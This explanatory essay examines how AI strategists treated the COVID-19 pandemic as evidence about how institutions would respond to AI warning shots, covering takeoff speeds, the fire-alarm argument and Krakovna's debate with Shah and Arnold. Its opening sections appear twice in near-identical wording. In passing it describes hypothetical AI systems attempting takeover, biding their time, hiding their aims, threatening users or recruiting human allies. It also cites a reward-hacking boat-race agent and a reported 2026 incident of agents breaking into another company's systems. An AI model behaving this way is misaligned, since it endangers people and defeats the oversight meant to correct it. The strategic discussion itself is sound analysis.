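# The COVID-19 pandemic as evidence about how society would respond to warnings about AI

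## Why AI strategists looked to the pandemic

COVID-19, a respiratory disease that doctors first noticed in the Chinese city of Wuhan at the end of 2019, spread across most of the world within three months. From March 2020 onward, people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence used the pandemic as evidence about how governments, companies and the public would behave if AI began to show signs of serious danger. Most were AI strategists, meaning writers and researchers who ask what people should do about advanced AI and in what order, rather than how to build it. Their main worry is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Nobody has lived through a catastrophe of that kind, so they argue from reference cases, past events that might predict how a similar future event will go.

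AI strategists disagreed about what the pandemic showed. Some pointed to governments that had seen earlier outbreaks of deadly viruses such as SARS, MERS and Ebola and still entered 2020 unprepared. Others pointed to lockdowns that few would have thought possible in January 2020, and to vaccines developed in under a year.

People began comparing the pandemic with larger dangers early on. Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, had just published *The Precipice*, in which he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. In a March 2020 interview for Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*, he did not count COVID-19 as a plausible existential threat, but he was troubled by how badly governments had prepared for something that experts had predicted. He argued that humanity learns mostly by trial and error, and that the will to pay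 for defences fades with the memory of the last error. Learning this way does great harm in pandemics, and it cannot work for a danger that allows only one error, unless people first make smaller errors and learn from them.

### How fast AI might take off

Whether smaller errors come first depends on the speed of takeoff, the field's term for AI's passage from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from modest to overwhelming capability so quickly that people get little experience of the systems in between. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "fast" for minutes to days, on a scale reproduced by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. No legislature can act in that time. Because there are hardly any early failures for society to respond to, safety depends almost entirely on what the developers did beforehand.

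In a gradual takeoff, which many sources call "slow", AI transforms the world over years, and weaker systems have large effects before the most powerful ones exist. These weaker systems can also fail in ways that people survive. How officials, companies and voters respond to those failures then helps determine the outcome.

The best-known definition of a slow takeoff comes from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), wanted a test that both sides of the debate could apply. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

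At growth of 3 per cent a year, roughly the recent rate, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in eight years requires growth of about 9 per cent a year, in four years about 19 per cent, in two years about 41 per cent, and in one year 100 per cent. Christiano's slow takeoff therefore means that, before output first doubles in a single year, the economy spends at least four years growing about six times as fast as it does now, which everyone would notice. The four years must be "complete", meaning that they end before the year of doubling begins. Otherwise any one-year doubling would fall within a four-year doubling, and every takeoff would count as slow.

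"Slow" is a poor label for this. On Bostrom's scale a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, and one lasting a few years is only "moderate". *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the researcher Tom Davidson's work, argues that a slow takeoff is in one sense faster than a fast one, because useful systems arrive earlier and AI is more capable at every date along the way. Davidson preferred to estimate directly how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of jobs to being able to automate all of them.

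Christiano expected the gradual course because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished version, so somebody will build it first, and a slightly worse version of a transformative AI would already transform a great deal. The main counterargument comes from evolution. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, yet chimpanzees have almost no technology. If AI crosses a similar threshold, the version just below it may be of little use. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for technology, whereas companies will select AI for usefulness at every step. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

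He also did not think a gradual takeoff would be safe in itself. Policymakers would have time to understand AI and respond to it, he wrote, but the change would be very rapid and take only a few years, and people could easily fail if they had not prepared. A government is in a similar position when cases of a disease double every few days, because it has time to act but not to start thinking from scratch.

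World output is an awkward measure for questions about public reaction, though. Businesses can take years to put a new technology to use, and AI could do serious harm while economic growth still looks ordinary. The relevant question is whether failures that people can see and survive come before any that they cannot, and that could happen without world output doubling.

### Warning shots, warning signs and fire alarms

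A warning sign is any evidence that a danger is coming, whether or not it has harmed anyone. In 1985 scientists reported measurements showing that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning badly. Although there had been no sudden disaster, governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later to phase out the chemicals responsible.

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of the worst case, that could lead people to act against a larger danger of the same kind. The usual example is the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant. About 30 people died within three months, and fallout spread across Europe. Public opinion there turned against nuclear power, Italy closed all its plants after a referendum, and the International Atomic Energy Agency drew up two treaties on nuclear accidents.

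Writers use both terms loosely, and some definitions include only warnings that succeed. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, the topic page *Warning shot* defines a warning shot as a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. Under that definition, a disaster that everyone ignored is not a warning shot, so warning shots work by definition. In the looser sense, a warning shot is an event that *could* lead people to act, whether or not they do.

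The fire alarm metaphor is about what people know about each other. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) took the idea from an experiment published in 1968 by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They had students answer a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time. Five of the eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, the student reacted only 10 per cent of the time. Each person glanced at the others, saw that they looked calm and stayed put.

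Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, pointed out that a ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. People still leave the building when it rings because everyone knows that everyone has heard it, so nobody will look foolish for walking out. He argued that no such alarm exists for artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's. In Grace's (2021) restatement, no future development will make alarm about AI socially acceptable, instead of embarrassing, to everyone at once. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested instead that alarms work because schools drill children to obey them. If that is right, practice matters as much as the signal, and a country that has been through one epidemic might do better in the next.

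In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked other researchers whether AI would produce any warning shots at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, posted the question on 26 March 2020, as much of the world was going into lockdown. He counted an event as a warning shot only if it changed the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had dismissed existential risk from AI. His example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that tries to take over the world but gets no further than North Korea. He thought such cases unlikely, because the system would have to be capable enough to frighten people but not "too smart to fail at takeover if it tried". Few systems would fall within that range, and one that did would probably realise that it was better to wait.

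A reply under Kokotajlo's question gave a messier forecast, in which AI employees embezzle funds, AI assistants threaten their users and AI soldiers desert. Developers would fix these failures one by one, until the only dangerous systems left were patient ones that hid their aims. The earlier failures would then serve as warnings only to the extent that people were willing to generalize from them. I have found no better statement of the link to pandemics, where an outbreak of one virus prepares people for another only if they are willing to generalize from it.

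## Why AI strategists looked to the pandemic

From March 2020, as COVID-19 spread around the world, people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence used the pandemic as evidence about how governments, companies and the public would behave if AI began to show signs of serious danger. Most of these people were AI strategists, meaning writers and researchers who ask what people should do about advanced AI, and in what order, rather than how to build it. Their main worry is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Nobody has lived through a catastrophe of that kind, so they argue from reference cases, which are past events that might predict how a similar future event will go.

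AI strategists disagreed about what the pandemic showed. Some pointed to governments that had seen deadly outbreaks of SARS, MERS and Ebola and still entered 2020 unprepared. Others pointed to lockdowns that few would have thought possible that January, and to vaccines that scientists developed in under a year.

Comparisons between the pandemic and larger dangers began early. Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, had just published *The Precipice*, in which he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six. In conversations in March 2020 for Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic*, he did not count COVID-19 itself as a plausible existential threat, but he was troubled by how badly governments had prepared for something experts had predicted. He argued that humanity learns mostly by trial and error, and that the will to pay for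 defences weakens as memory of the last error fades. Learning this way does a lot of damage in pandemics, and it cannot work for a danger that allows only one error unless people first learn from smaller ones.

### How fast AI might take off

Whether smaller errors come first depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage of AI from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In a fast takeoff, AI passes from modest to overwhelming capability so quickly that people get little experience of the systems in between. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "fast" for takeoffs lasting minutes to days, on a scale reproduced by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. No legislature can act that quickly. Safety then depends almost entirely on what the developers did beforehand, and society's response to early failures matters little because there are so few of them.

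In a gradual takeoff, which many sources call "slow", AI transforms the world over years, and weaker systems have large effects before the most powerful ones exist. These weaker systems can fail in ways that people survive, and how officials, companies and voters respond helps determine the outcome.

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives the best-known definition of a slow takeoff. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

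At growth of 3 per cent a year, roughly the recent rate, world output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in eight years requires growth of about 9 per cent a year, in four years about 19 per cent, in two years about 41 per cent, and in one year 100 per cent. Christiano's slow takeoff therefore means that before the economy becomes unrecognizable, it grows about six times as fast as it does now for at least four years, which everyone would notice. Those four years have to end before the year of doubling begins. Otherwise any one-year doubling would fall within a four-year doubling, and every takeoff would count as slow.

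"Slow" is a poor label for this. On Bostrom's scale, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, and one lasting a few years is "moderate". *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten about the researcher Tom Davidson's work, argues that a slow takeoff is in one sense faster than a fast one, because useful systems arrive earlier and AI is more capable at every date along the way. Davidson preferred to estimate how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20 per cent of jobs to AI that could automate all of them.

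Christiano expected the gradual course because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the finished one, so somebody will build it first, and a slightly worse version of a transformative AI would already transform a great deal. The main counterargument is that chimpanzees have almost no technology even though their brains are about a third the size of ours, so if AI crosses a similar threshold, the version just below it may be of little use. Christiano replied that evolution was not really selecting chimpanzees for technology, whereas companies will select AI for usefulness at every step. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

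He also didn't think a gradual takeoff would be safe in itself. He wrote that policymakers would have time to understand AI and respond to it, but that the whole process would take only a few years of very rapid change, and people could easily fail if they had not prepared. Governments are in a similar position when cases of a disease double every few days, because they have time to act but not to start thinking from scratch.

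World output is an awkward measure for questions about public reaction, though. Businesses can take years to put a new technology to use, and AI could do serious harm while economic growth still looks ordinary. Public reaction depends on whether failures that people can see and survive come before any that they cannot, and the survivable ones could come first without world output doubling.

### Warning shots, warning signs and fire alarms

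A warning sign is any evidence that a danger is coming, whether or not it has harmed anyone. Jeffrey Heninger's *Examples of Warning Signs* (AI Impacts, 2023) includes the 1985 discovery of a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The evidence came from measurements rather than a sudden disaster, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals responsible.

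A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of the worst case, that could lead people to act against a larger danger of the same kind. The 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant is an example. It killed about 30 people within three months and spread fallout across Europe, where public opinion turned against nuclear power. Italy closed all its nuclear plants after a referendum, and the International Atomic Energy Agency created two treaties on nuclear accidents.

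Writers use both terms loosely, and some include success in the definition. The topic page *Warning shot* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where much of this debate takes place, defines the term as a global catastrophe that reduces existential risk by making people more concerned about future catastrophes. Under that definition, a disaster that everyone ignored is not a warning shot, so the claim that warning shots work is true by definition. In the looser sense, a warning shot is an event that *could* lead people to act, whether or not they do.

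A fire alarm is a signal that makes it socially safe to react. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) took this idea from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students placed with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent of the time. Each person saw that the others looked calm and did not react.

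Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, pointed out that a ringing fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. People still leave the building when it rings, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it and nobody will look foolish for walking out. He argued that there will be no such signal for artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a human's. Grace (2021) restated this as the claim that no future development will make alarm about AI acceptable, rather than embarrassing, to everyone at once. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that alarms work because adults drill children to obey them. If that is right, practice matters as well as the signal, and a country that has been through one epidemic might respond better to the next.

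Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked other researchers whether AI would produce any warning shots at all on 26 March 2020, as much of the world was going into lockdown. In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an event counted only if it changed the minds of more than half of the relevant people who had dismissed existential risk from AI. His example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician that tries to take over the world but gets no further than North Korea. He thought such cases unlikely because few systems would be capable enough to frighten people and yet not "too smart to fail at takeover if it tried", and a system in that range would probably wait before trying.

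A reply to Kokotajlo's question gave a messier forecast, in which AI employees embezzle funds, AI assistants threaten their users and AI soldiers desert. Developers would eliminate these failures one by one, perhaps until the only dangerous systems left were patient ones that hid their aims. The earlier failures would then have served as warnings only to the extent that people were willing to generalize from them. Whether an outbreak of one virus prepares a country for another depends on the same willingness.

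Events so far have favoured the messier forecast. *Preparing for a warning shot*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the older expectation of no warning to Yudkowsky and Bostrom and gives reasons to doubt it. Developers now replace their models often, so a system that expects to be replaced might make a clumsy attempt early. AI abilities are also uneven, and a system could overrate its own. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, a reader commented that this seemed to be the kind of event the post described.

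People do not always react to events in proportion to the harm. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did harm too small to measure, yet no company began building a new plant in the United States for decades afterwards, though regulators were already tightening the rules and utilities had cancelled many projects before the accident. Mad cow disease had little to do with genetically modified crops, but opposition to those crops rose sharply across Europe in the years after the disease reached humans. However, AI Impacts mostly collected events that campaigners had used, so its collection cannot show how often an alarming event changes nothing.

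*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists other conditions an event must meet to serve as a warning shot. It has to happen, and early enough to matter. It has to be vivid, sudden and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, though they might as easily call for more AI in defence, and somebody has to have a policy ready. The post argues for halting frontier AI development now, so a demanding list suits its purpose, but the conditions are sensible. It cites COVID-19 as a case of enormous harm that led to surprisingly little prevention.

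### The pandemic in outline

The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, counts COVID-19 cases and deaths from the day of the first reports from Wuhan. Our World in Data republishes these counts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | Health officials in Wuhan report a cluster of pneumonia cases of unknown cause |
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the genome of a new coronavirus |
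| 23 January 2020 | Chinese authorities close off Wuhan |
| 30 January 2020 | WHO declares an international public health emergency |
| 9 March 2020 | Italy's government announces a national lockdown |
| 11 March 2020 | WHO's director-general describes the outbreak as a pandemic |
| 23 March 2020 | Britain's prime minister orders people to stay at home |
| 9 November 2020 | Pfizer and BioNTech announce that their vaccine works in a large trial |
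| 8 December 2020 | British health workers give the first doses of that vaccine outside a trial |

The best measure of the toll is excess deaths, the number of deaths above what was expected from earlier trends. It includes people who were never tested and people who died of other conditions because hospitals could not treat them. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) puts excess deaths from 2020 to 2023 at 22.1 million, compared with the 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths that countries reported. Nearly half of the excess deaths, 10.4 million, occurred in 2021, after the first vaccinations. Many writers still cite WHO's earlier estimate of about 15 million, which covers only 2020 and 2021. Global Issues' *Nearly 15 million deaths directly or indirectly linked to COVID-19* (2022) reported that estimate, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million.

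### What the pandemic seemed able to answer

The pandemic had advantages as a reference case that Chernobyl and the ozone hole lacked. Nearly every government faced the same problem within a few weeks, and journalists and scientists recorded the responses day by day. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, explicitly compared the pandemic to a gradual AI takeoff in a May 2020 essay. The pandemic is only one case, and how much can be inferred from it is a separate matter, but it seemed that strategists could use it to answer three questions on which safety in a gradual takeoff depends.

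The pandemic offered evidence about whether institutions learn from smaller events. SARS, MERS and Ebola came before COVID-19 roughly as early AI failures might come before a later disaster, and governments had 17 years after SARS to draw conclusions.

AI strategists looked to the pandemic for evidence of whether leaders act on early signs of a threat. Sixty days passed between the lockdown of Wuhan and Britain's stay-at-home order. For most of that time the virus was visibly spreading but there were still few cases outside China, so leaders had to decide based on a forecast, as they would with AI.

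The pandemic was also a test of whether governments reform after a disaster. Millions of people had already died, so governments had about as strong a reason to prepare for the next pandemic as they could have had short of an existential catastrophe.

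## The argument from SARS and the first weeks of 2020

Victoria Krakovna labelled her short essay *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) "fairly speculative". She began with the usual reasons for thinking that a gradual takeoff would be safer than a fast one. People could learn from their experience of weaker AI, act on warning signs, and have time to agree that there was a serious problem. Krakovna argued that the pandemic had offered the same opportunities and that most of the world's institutions had wasted them.

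### What Krakovna argued

Krakovna compared the weaker AI systems of a gradual takeoff to SARS, which reached many countries in 2003 but did not spread worldwide as COVID-19 did. Governments learned some useful lessons from SARS, but in her view they failed to apply them to a virus that behaved differently.

She named two differences: people without symptoms could spread COVID-19, and it had "higher virulence". The second is wrong if virulence means deadliness, since SARS killed about one in ten of its known patients and COVID-19 a far smaller share. But the first mattered a great deal. People with SARS were most infectious once they were visibly ill, so health workers could stop an outbreak by finding and isolating the sick. With COVID-19, the same method misses much of the spread. Similarly, a safety measure that works on weak AI systems may depend on a feature of those systems, such as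 failing visibly, and stop working on a stronger system that lacks it.

Krakovna wrote that Western countries had at least a month's warning while the epidemic was spreading in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing. Experts had also warned for many years that a coronavirus outbreak was likely, yet most governments had not built up medical supplies. She acknowledged that some governments did much better than others, but most had failed to take cheap precautions against a danger that was well known and easy to picture. She took this as a bad sign for general AI, a danger that is less tangible and less well understood.

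Past epidemics and the news from China could also have led people to agree early that COVID-19 was serious, but in March 2020 people were still calling it "overblown" and "just like the flu". Anyone who wanted a timely response had to act before there was a consensus and risk seeming to panic, while people who dismissed the danger were seen as prudent sceptics. Krakovna expected the same with AI. She thought Yudkowsky's claim that there will be no fire alarm for general AI would hold even in a gradual takeoff, because people could keep dismissing each advance as not real AI until general AI arrived.

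Waiting for agreement is dangerous when a threat grows exponentially. If cases double every three days, they double seven times in three weeks, so a government that waits that long for doubters to agree faces 128 times as many cases.

Krakovna wrote that unless more competent institutions exist by the time general AI arrives, it is not clear that a gradual takeoff would be much safer than a fast one. Competent institutions here are governments and other bodies that can notice a danger, plan for it and act in time. She considered whether a gradual takeoff might produce better institutions, since competent ones could replace those that failed to keep up with the pace of change. But the old institutions might fail before anyone had built new ones.

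Krakovna claimed only that extra time does little good if institutions do not use it, not that a gradual takeoff would end in disaster. To rebut her, a critic has to show that institutions would handle AI better than they handled the virus, or that the virus is the wrong comparison. People argued both in the comments under her essay.

One commenter went further than Krakovna and suspected that a gradual takeoff might be more dangerous than a sudden one. Even if the first powerful AIs are aligned, a head start over unaligned ones helps them less when progress is gradual, and keeping them aligned will probably put them at a disadvantage. Institutions would then have to prevent unaligned systems, or shut them down quickly, for long enough to let the aligned ones get ahead, so even more would depend on how competent those institutions are.

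### Shah's objections

The most detailed reply came from Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter and summarized Krakovna's essay there in June 2020. He agreed that the response to COVID-19 had been worse than it could have been, but he doubted that AI would bring the same failures, because he saw important differences between the two cases.

Shah wrote that the pandemic had created many problems people had no experience with, for example in supply chains. He guessed that in an earlier epidemic, a country short of masks would have bought them from a country without the disease, but in 2020 there was no such country. With AI, he expected the effects of failures to change dramatically as systems became more powerful, while the underlying causes stayed much the same, which would let researchers study those causes early, in weaker systems.

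Raymond Arnold, who helps run the discussion site LessWrong, was surprised that anyone would expect AI, which has no precedent, to bring fewer new problems than a pandemic. He also denied that novelty explained what had gone wrong in the pandemic. By his account, the US Food and Drug Administration had hampered efforts to expand testing, and hospitals had not started reusing protective equipment, although they would clearly have to within a month. Governments had waited three weeks to declare lockdowns, although simple arithmetic showed that they needed to act quickly. News media had played down the risk, and health agencies had made misleading statements. Arnold argued that people already understood these problems and that some countries had coped using the same information.

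Shah accepted this and added a note to his comment saying that "we failed even at existing, known problems", so novelty did not explain away the failure. However, the newsletter's summary still contains his original objection, and he did not abandon it entirely. He thought countries could plausibly have suppressed the virus completely with what they knew, but he still believed that limiting the damage once it had spread involved new problems. Krakovna asked him for an example other than the shortage of protective equipment, which she thought was easy to predict. He mentioned worries about food supplies and the difficulty of deciding what the first long stay-at-home orders in the United States should cover. These are weak examples, because most of the failures on Arnold's list came earlier.

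Another commenter doubted that weak AI systems would reveal every cause of failure. For example, an AI might learn to value humans and later come to understand the world in terms of atoms, making it unclear what its values applied to. This commenter said that if people can only solve problems after encountering them, the baseline prediction should be doom. Shah replied that humans have made the same change in understanding, so AI systems should make it before they reach human level, while developers could still notice any trouble.

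He added that much depends on what counts as encountering a problem. Researchers at OpenAI had trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game, and the boat circled collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. If the problem is described narrowly, as one boat misbehaving on one level of one game, solving it prepares nobody for anything else. But it could also be described so broadly, as AI systems sometimes failing to benefit people, that solving it would mean solving alignment.

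Shah did not see how to take this disagreement further, but SARS helps clarify it. After 2003, a health ministry could have prepared for another SARS outbreak, for any new coronavirus, or for any respiratory infection that spreads across borders. Broader preparation would have helped more in 2020. Krakovna is in effect complaining that most governments prepared too narrowly.

Shah also expected people to have more time to respond to AI. Most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. He assumed this was too slow for the virus, but he expected decision-makers to have several years in a gradual AI takeoff. He admitted that AI might never produce a single crisis that forces quick decisions, and that warning signs might not lead to action specifically on existential risk.

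That admission weakens his objection. Governments acted in March 2020 because the danger was by then close and visible. Most had done little in the years before, although they knew of the danger and had plenty of time to prepare. The pandemic is therefore more discouraging about how governments respond when they have years of warning than when they have only weeks.

Another difference was that alignment researchers hope to prevent the problem altogether, by learning from failures in weak systems so that nobody deploys a powerful system with the same flaw. Shah wrote that he too would be pessimistic if the plan were to notice failures in powerful systems and then quickly mobilize institutions. Krakovna replied that people can also prevent pandemics, by reducing contact with wild animals that carry viruses and by improving laboratory safety. Shah agreed that such measures would make pandemics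 rarer, though they could not eliminate them, and said that he had summarized his point badly. He meant that a fair test of institutions would be whether they took worthwhile precautions before anyone knew that COVID-19 was coming. He did not know enough epidemiology to say whether they had.

A reasonable test of whether a precaution is worth taking is whether the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm, exceeds its cost. The chance has to be the one people could have estimated at the time, so the fact that a pandemic then happened does not settle the matter. Krakovna's essay partly meets this test, since she called the neglected precautions cheap and said that experts had warned for years, but she gave no figures for the cost or the chance.

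Shah also mentioned a more hopeful argument, which he did not accept. Compared with no response at all, humanity had kept deaths from COVID-19 to a fraction of what they could have been, so someone who relied purely on precedent should expect people to prevent the worst effects of AI too, but to suffer some bad ones short of extinction. He meant this as a reply to people who compare the response with the best one possible, list civilization's failures, and predict failure at alignment.

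Arnold did not expect the same institutions to fail with AI, but he thought some other regulator, or a department inside a large company, might use the one tool it had to justify its existence. If technology companies made most of the decisions, he expected failures to come from their internal politics. If the military took over a project, he expected the typical failures of government. He also predicted that several companies would have similar technology two years before the decisive change. Some would be as cautious as New Zealand and Singapore had been with the virus, and others would lack the political will to slow down. This unevenness would be more dangerous with AI, because a cautious company cannot protect itself from a careless rival's powerful AI the way New Zealand could protect itself from the virus by closing its border.

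This did not match Shah's impression of people who work on AI governance. He distrusted any explanation in which a small group of people working full time on something behaves very irrationally given its own goals. He also thought institutions might adopt terrible policies, notice the mistake and fix it. He was willing to defend the claim that the probability of extinction in a gradual takeoff is below 80 per cent, and probably below 50 per cent, arguing that people could agree not to build powerful AI if alignment turned out to be impossible. These figures are upper limits rather than his best estimate, and they depend on an ability to coordinate that Krakovna and Arnold thought the pandemic had called into question.

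### Which kind of takeoff the pandemic resembled

Matthew Barnett, who writes about forecasting AI, thought that the pandemic had more in common with a fast takeoff than a gradual one. The virus appeared suddenly at the start of 2020, as a very powerful AI would in a fast takeoff. In a gradual takeoff, the effects of AI would be as obvious as cars are to anyone who goes outside. COVID-19 was easier to dismiss, according to Barnett, because its effects were not clearly visible in everyone's surroundings and it took months of careful data analysis to show that it was worse than seasonal flu. People also saw the disease as natural, and it mainly killed the old, whose deaths in practice concern people less.

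Another reader replied that there had been warnings before the virus appeared. Swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had caused alarm in the previous two decades, and Bill Gates had publicly warned of something worse, yet most Western countries had not taken basic precautions. The comparison with a fast takeoff would work best in a world that had never seen such an epidemic.

Krakovna agreed with this reply, but she had first meant to compare the pandemic with a takeoff lasting months, and she still thought the response during 2020 matched that scenario best. She thought the general level of readiness before 2020 was a better match for a gradual takeoff. She granted that AI would probably improve more steadily than epidemics get worse, which she called a reason for optimism, and said she was not very confident in the analogy.

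The division weakens her essay more than she acknowledged. The failure to apply the lessons of SARS and the years of neglected expert warnings date from before 2020, but the wasted month and the talk of flu in March were part of the response, so by her own account they are evidence about a takeoff lasting months. The division most weakens her argument about consensus, because a public that took two months to agree on the danger would be quick for a takeoff lasting years.

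She had another reason to expect slow agreement about AI. People can see the economic effects of a technology without realizing that a much more powerful version is close, and they are bad at reacting to exponential trends. If every home had a general-purpose robot, she wrote, some people would take the risks of general AI more seriously, while others would point out that their robot was not trying to take over the world. She expected the share of worried people to rise steadily, with no widespread consensus until late. This is plausible, but it relies more on the robot example than on evidence from the pandemic.

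### How far people changed their minds

Wei Dai, a computer scientist and longtime participant in debates about AI risk, asked Krakovna whether the pandemic had changed her overall assessment of that risk. She called it "a minor update". The response to the pandemic had mildly surprised her, given what she already thought of institutions. Dai had already been pessimistic, and he said the pandemic had mostly given him a clearer picture of how coordination and institutions were likely to fail.

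People who expect little of institutions should not change their minds much when institutions fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a failure like that of early 2020 is three times as likely if institutions are incompetent as if they are competent. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should become 75 per cent confident that institutions are incompetent, while someone who was already 90 per cent confident should move only to about 96 per cent. Krakovna could therefore reasonably make a minor update while someone who had trusted governments more made a large one.

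Dai also wondered whether prominent researchers had raised their estimates of the risk. He recalled that Christiano and Ord had both put it at around 10 per cent, and that the career advice organization 80,000 Hours had put the chance of a serious catastrophe from AI at between 1 and 10 per cent. Another commenter doubted that this range had ever been the consensus. From conversations in 2017, the commenter had concluded that at least 80 per cent of the safety researchers at five leading organizations thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance that unsolved technical problems would permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. A third commenter put the chance of unaligned AI ending civilization at about 75 per cent. None of them gave separate figures for before and after the pandemic, so the discussion does not show how much the pandemic changed their estimates.

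The gloomiest commenter noted that deaths per million in the median European country were more than ten times those in the most successful places, such as Taiwan. From this the commenter suggested that nobody has found signs of alien life because a species builds a civilization when it is only just able to run one, and then fails at anything harder. But Taiwan fits poorly with a claim about a whole species, because it shows that people could do much better.

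Dai also predicted that, under current political systems, AI risk would become politicized and an unaligned or otherwise dangerous AI would easily find human "allies" to help prevent an effective response. He thought competent institutions would therefore require large reforms of democratic politics. He had little hope of these, because political dysfunction is so well known that people would already have found and applied any easy fix. Krakovna had made her pessimism conditional on institutions failing to improve, and Dai dropped that condition. She agreed that improving institutions is very hard. She suggested that people might be able to use powerful but not fully general AI to improve them in a gradual takeoff, though she was unsure how well this would work.

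The pandemic can provide evidence for only part of this prediction. Americans divided along party lines over masks in 2020, although a virus cannot argue or make promises. They could divide over AI in the same way, even if no AI tried to influence them. An AI that recruited supporters would add a difficulty that governments did not face with COVID-19.

### Krakovna's review of her essay

Krakovna wrote her essay a few months into the pandemic. A later post by another writer, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, objects that earlier essays came out during the crisis, too soon for a full account. Krakovna returned to the subject in the winter of 2021–22, around the time of LessWrong's vote on the best posts of 2020. She still endorsed the essay's claims and the overall analogy, and added examples from the time since.

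Alpha, a more contagious variant of the virus, spread through Britain in late 2020. Krakovna wrote that the government put off a lockdown because it did not want to "cancel Christmas", even though people knew by then that timely lockdowns work much better. She listed this as a failure to learn from experience, but it differs from the failure to apply the lessons of SARS. Ministers had faced the same disease nine months earlier, so they knew what to do without having to generalize from another disease, but they found it politically difficult.

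People were also slow to accept the importance of masks and airborne transmission. Many buildings that Krakovna visited still seemed to put a lot of effort into disinfecting surfaces, although transmission through surfaces was insignificant. This was the opposite of the failure in her original essay, because people took a precaution early and kept it up after better evidence had arrived. She also noted that the virus might have come from a laboratory, and that as far as she knew, this possibility had led to no significant new effort to ban gain-of-function research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities.

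Krakovna believed, however, that governments had generally responded faster to Omicron, the variant that spread around the world at the end of 2021, than to the original virus. This gave her some hope that institutions get better at reacting to warning signs with practice, at least when the signs resemble ones they have seen before. Disasters caused by narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, might then improve the response to later warnings.

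She gave no dates to support the claim about speed, and some of the quickest measures against Omicron were travel bans. In the same review she criticized Canada and Britain for imposing such bans when the variant was already spreading there, too late to work. Omicron was also a variant of a virus that governments had been fighting for almost two years. Reacting to it faster required much less generalization than applying the lessons of SARS to COVID-19, or the lessons of a narrow AI disaster to general AI.

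## What governments had learned from SARS, MERS and Ebola

Krakovna wrote that governments learned some useful lessons from SARS and then failed to apply them to COVID-19. This fits some countries much better than others. South Korea and Taiwan each changed their rules after a deadly outbreak and used the new rules within weeks of the first reports from Wuhan. British officials also drew many of the right lessons in their reports, some of them several times, but did not put most of them into practice.

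### The outbreaks and the reforms

Coronaviruses cause SARS and MERS. SARS emerged in southern China in late 2002 and spread through hospitals and by air travel until health workers stopped it in the summer of 2003. MERS appeared in the Middle East in 2012, and a single traveller took it to South Korea in 2015. Ebola is an unrelated virus that spreads through blood and other body fluids. The outbreak that began in Guinea at the end of 2013 was by far the largest on record. The counts below are from WHO.

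| Outbreak | Cases | Deaths | Worst-affected places | Reforms that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2002–03 | About 8,100 | 774 | Mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Singapore, Toronto | Taiwan's epidemic command centre (2004), Canada's national public health agency (2004), revised International Health Regulations (2005) |
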